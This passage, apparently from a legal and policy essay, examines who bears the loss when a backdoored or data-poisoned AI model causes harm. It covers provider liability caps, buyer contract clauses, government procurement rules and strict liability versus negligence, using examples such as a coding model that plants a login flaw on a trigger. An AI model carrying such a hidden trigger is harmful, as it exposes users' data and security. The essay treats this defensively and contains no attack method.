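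If an outsider planted the backdoor, the customer would first have to show that the provider broke a promise or a legal duty. Depending on what OpenAI's documentation says, the customer could argue that a model that writes insecure code on command does not match it. If the model leaked the customer's data, the customer could also rely on the provider's duty of confidentiality. Either claim would normally be subject to the cap.

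Preview versions of models come with even less protection. OpenAI's *Service Terms* exclude them from its indemnities, and the main agreement rules out any liability for them.

Anthropic and OpenAI also send disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so other customers might never learn that someone had brought a claim about a backdoor.

### A $2 million loss under a $40,000 cap

Suppose an online shop pays $40,000 a year for a coding model. A backdoor makes the model leave a security flaw in the shop's login system, and thieves use it to steal customer records. The shop spends $400,000 on investigation and repairs and $600,000 on compensating customers, and loses $1 million in profit from missed sales. The table shows the most it could recover if it won its case.

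| Terms and circumstances | Most the shop could recover |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's or OpenAI's standard terms, ordinary carelessness | $40,000 |
| OpenAI's standard terms, breach of its promised security measures | $40,000 |
| OpenAI's standard terms, gross negligence or wilful misconduct | $2 million |
| A negotiated cap of five times the annual fees | $200,000 |
| A negotiated cap of $1 million for backdoors | $1 million |

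The contract term behind the second row is easy to misread. OpenAI normally excludes liability for lost profits, and a breach of its security measures lifts that exclusion but not the cap. The shop's other losses already exceed the $40,000 cap, so the exception doesn't increase what the shop can recover.

Timing could reduce the figure further, because OpenAI counts the fees paid in the 12 months before "the event giving rise to liability". With a dormant backdoor, the two sides could dispute which event that is. If the event is the model's writing of the faulty code, three months after the shop signed up, the shop had paid only $10,000 by then. If it is the theft a year later, the cap is $40,000.

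ConductAtlas (2026) warns that a business with a critical system on Google Cloud could lose far more than a year's fees. But providers have a serious reason to cap their liability, because one backdoor could harm all their customers at once. If 5,000 shops each paid $40,000 a year and lost $2 million, the provider would collect $200 million in annual fees, while the losses would total $10 billion, an amount few companies could insure against.

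### Clauses a buyer can ask for

A buyer who can negotiate should ask for a higher liability cap, and also for clauses that make harm less likely or produce evidence for a later claim.

| Clause | What it achieves | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A statement of which model the product was built from, where its training data came from and how the provider screened it | Lets the buyer choose a reference model, and gives it a claim if the statement is false | No provider can honestly promise that public web data contains no poison |
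| Notice before any change to the model, system prompt or host | Tells the buyer when to repeat its tests | OpenAI's standard notice covers only updates that materially reduce functionality, which a new backdoor need not do |
| Access for an independent auditor to weights, training records and old versions | Allows tests that are impossible through the API | OpenAI's standard audit reports cover its security controls, which is a different subject |
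| A duty to warn customers of a suspected backdoor within a fixed time | Lets the buyer stop using the model before an attacker strikes | "Suspected" needs a definition, such as a harmful response that the provider has reproduced |
| A right to suspend use without paying | Removes the cost of acting on an early warning | Any promise to spend a minimum amount must be suspended too |
| An indemnity for harm from backdoors | Moves the cost to the provider | The ordinary cap must not apply to it |

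The right to suspend matters because a buyer that stops sending requests may still have to pay. Under OpenAI's agreement, a customer generally can't cancel a minimum spending commitment. If it ends the contract early without a breach by OpenAI, the unpaid remainder is due immediately. Without a right to suspend, a buyer with an alarming but inconclusive test result may have to choose between using a suspect model and paying for one it doesn't use.

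The wording of the indemnity matters most. If it covers only backdoors that someone "deliberately planted", the buyer will have to prove intent, which it can seldom do from the model's answers. A better clause would describe what the model did, for example:

*The provider will pay for losses caused by behaviour that appears under a specific condition, that the documentation does not disclose, and that exposes data, weakens security or takes an action the customer did not authorise, whoever caused the behaviour.*

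The provider will object, fairly, that this clause also covers accidents of training, such as the weaker code that CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1. But the buyer needs that coverage because neither side may ever find out whether the behaviour was deliberate. They could agree on a separate cap and let an independent tester decide whether the behaviour meets the clause's description. The clause should also cover the buyer's own losses, since an ordinary indemnity pays only for claims by outsiders.

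### Which buyers can get them

Governments have the strongest bargaining position, but even they can't dictate terms. On 6 March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the United States government, published a draft clause for AI contracts. According to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), the clause would have required contractors to identify every AI system they used, and could have applied to existing contracts as well as new ones. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) adds that the clause set rules for where the AI came from and how contractors managed changes to it, and would have overridden sellers' own terms.

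Industry objected, and the GSA published a narrower version on 17 June. PilieroMazza reports that the revised clause applies only where a language model processes government data, but sets more detailed requirements in those cases. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions to contractors, including protection for trade secrets in the documents they must supply and a chance to correct a breach before the government ends the contract. The clause was still a proposal in July, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

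The original draft also defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States (GSA, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). A rule about origin could exclude a foreign provider that the government distrusts, but poisoned web pages can backdoor an American model as easily as any other.

European public bodies can start from model clauses that an EU-backed group of public buyers updated in March 2025. The clauses for high-risk systems count new versions as part of the AI system (Public Buyers Community, 2025), so a supplier can't escape its duties by replacing the model. They also require detailed audit arrangements and make each side indemnify the other for the data it supplies, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*. These indemnities come closest to covering a poisoned dataset. But the clauses are not binding,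 and JD Supra's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* notes that they leave liability in general to the rest of the contract.

Suppliers may refuse such terms when the law doesn't require them. Baker McKenzie, commenting on an earlier draft of the EU clauses, saw no clear reason why the supplier of an ordinary AI system would accept duties that the law imposes only for high-risk systems.

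Large private customers can also negotiate their contracts. In January 2026, the software company ServiceNow signed a three-year deal with OpenAI that reportedly includes a revenue commitment, according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026). The companies did not disclose the terms, so outsiders do not know whether they cover backdoors.

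A shop that spends $40,000 a year will usually have to accept a large provider's standard contract. It may have more success negotiating with a small intermediary that wants its business. Sanchez-Graells's *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* describes clauses from the Society for Computers and Law that both sides can use as a starting point. But an indemnity from an intermediary with $500,000 in assets and no insurance can't cover a $2 million loss. The shop should ask for proof of insurance and put more effort into limiting what the model can do.

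### A backdoor that nobody was careless about

Most buyers can't negotiate their contracts, so legislators and courts will have to decide who bears much of the loss from a backdoor. Any rule will be hardest to apply when no one who can pay for the loss did anything wrong.

Suppose an outsider who is never found publishes poisoned web pages, and a provider trains a model on them. The provider had screened its data sensibly, and it scanned the finished model with the best available tools and found nothing. The backdoor later costs the online shop $2 million and makes the heating company's controller scald Anna.

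### Making the provider pay

One view is that the provider should bear the loss because only it can inspect both the weights and the training data. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would move American law in this direction by treating AI systems as products. People could sue developers for defective design, failure to warn and unreasonably dangerous products, among other things. The bill would also stop developers from using their contracts with deployers to limit this liability unreasonably. The sponsors argue that companies will design safer products if victims can take them to court.

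A provider can also spread the cost across its customers. If one customer in 1,000 lost $2 million each year, the provider could cover the loss by adding $2,000 to every customer's annual bill. That is 5% of what the shop spends, and much easier to bear than a loss that could put it out of business.

But in the test case, the provider used its access and still found nothing. The strongest reply to this view is that the users could have prevented more of the harm. The heating company could have built in a temperature limit, and the shop could have had a security specialist review its login code. If the provider always pays, users have less reason to take these precautions, and careful users will subsidise careless ones through higher prices. A rule could meet this objection by reducing what a business recovers if it left out a cheap and obvious safeguard, while still compensating Anna in full.

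### Sharing responsibility along the supply chain

ShanShan Pa, a compliance specialist writing for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, borrows a framework from cloud computing that gives each company its own duties. Pa compares the provider to a car manufacturer, a platform that builds on the language model to a dealer, and the customer to a driver. Under this framework, the provider must secure the model and its training environment. The platform must pass on the provider's terms, control access, and keep logs. The customer must check the model's output and is "ultimately responsible for how they operate the car".

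This division suits ordinary failures because each duty falls on someone able to perform it. It also gives the user a good reason to restrict an agent's permissions, which the provider can't do from outside. But a user can't inspect a model behind an API for a backdoor that activates only on certain inputs. The user can also review code the model has written and still miss a flaw designed to escape notice.

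A bigger gap is that a list of tasks doesn't determine who pays when everyone has completed theirs. In the test case, the provider secured its model, the platform kept its logs and the shop reviewed its code, but the shop still lost $2 million. Without a further rule, the shop bears the loss, as it would under the provider's standard contract. Supporters of shared responsibility could fill this gap by fixing each party's share of any unexplained loss in advance, but they would need to justify those shares.

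### Strict liability or negligence

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Gabriel Weil defends strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, an article due to appear in 2027. Weil is concerned that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the full cost, and that victims will rarely be able to identify the precaution a developer should have taken. Renee Henson, another legal scholar, defends strict liability for catastrophic harm from AI, comparing AI to other abnormally dangerous activities.

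Strict liability could give providers a financial reason to fund research on detecting poisoning. Suppose poisoning that current methods can't detect costs a provider's customers $10 million a year, and spending $4 million a year on better detection would halve those losses. Under negligence law, a provider that already takes reasonable care owes nothing, so it has little financial reason to spend the money. Strict liability would make the provider pay for the losses, so the $4 million would reduce what it owes by $5 million a year.

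Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it better accounts for a risky activity's benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose a model creates $100 million of value, of which its provider keeps $20 million, and causes $30 million of harm. A provider that had to pay for all the harm would withdraw the model, even though its net benefit is $70 million. This argument is stronger for a free model than for a commercial API, whose provider can raise prices to capture more of the benefit.

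In the test case, neither Anna nor the shop would recover anything from the provider under negligence law. Ramakrishnan's proposed rule for clear malfunctions could get Anna's case to a jury, but a provider that proved it had taken reasonable care should still win. Strict liability would probably compensate Anna, as European product law already does. It might not help the shop, because courts have traditionally used strict liability for dangerous activities to compensate physical harm. Henson's version of strict liability covers only catastrophes, so it would help neither of them.

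Under both rules, fear of liability can still discourage a provider from looking for backdoors. Ramakrishnan thinks no change to liability rules can fully fix this, so the article calls for government bodies or neutral outside experts with the power to make sure that developers investigate and reduce the risks of their models.

### Certification in return for legal protection

Providers might give outside experts the access they need in return for some legal protection. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposes that governments authorise and oversee private bodies that certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of models. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced the same year, had a similar structure. An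 early version offered certified developers protection in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage, but the bill did not pass that year.

Certification is attractive for backdoors because certifiers could see the weights and training data that users can't. A provider that must open its records anyway, and gains protection by doing so, also has less reason to avoid looking for problems. With attestation, customers could also confirm that they were using the certified model.

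The main objection to certification is that no known test can certify that a model has no backdoor. A certificate can show only that the provider did what the certifier required, and a provider that has earned legal protection may see no reason to do more. Certifiers that compete for developers' fees could also attract business by requiring less. A law could discourage this by ending the protection of every developer whose certifier loses its authorisation, which would give developers a reason to choose a strict certifier.

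The scheme's effect on the test case depends on what the protection covers. Ball's proposal covers misuse by customers, which arguably doesn't include a backdoor that an outsider planted in the model, so ordinary negligence law would still apply. The early version of the California bill would have made Anna's claim harder. In both cases, a careful provider would probably pay nothing, and certification would leave Anna and the shop no better off.

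A compensation fund could fill this gap. The United States has had one for vaccines since the 1980s, financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against. People with certain injuries can claim from the fund without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and the manufacturer gets substantial protection from lawsuits. Certified AI providers could pay into a similar fund in proportion to their sales. It could pay Anna promptly, but its designers would have to decide whether to cover business losses too. If one backdoor cost 5,000 shops $2 million each, the claims would total $10 billion and could empty the fund.
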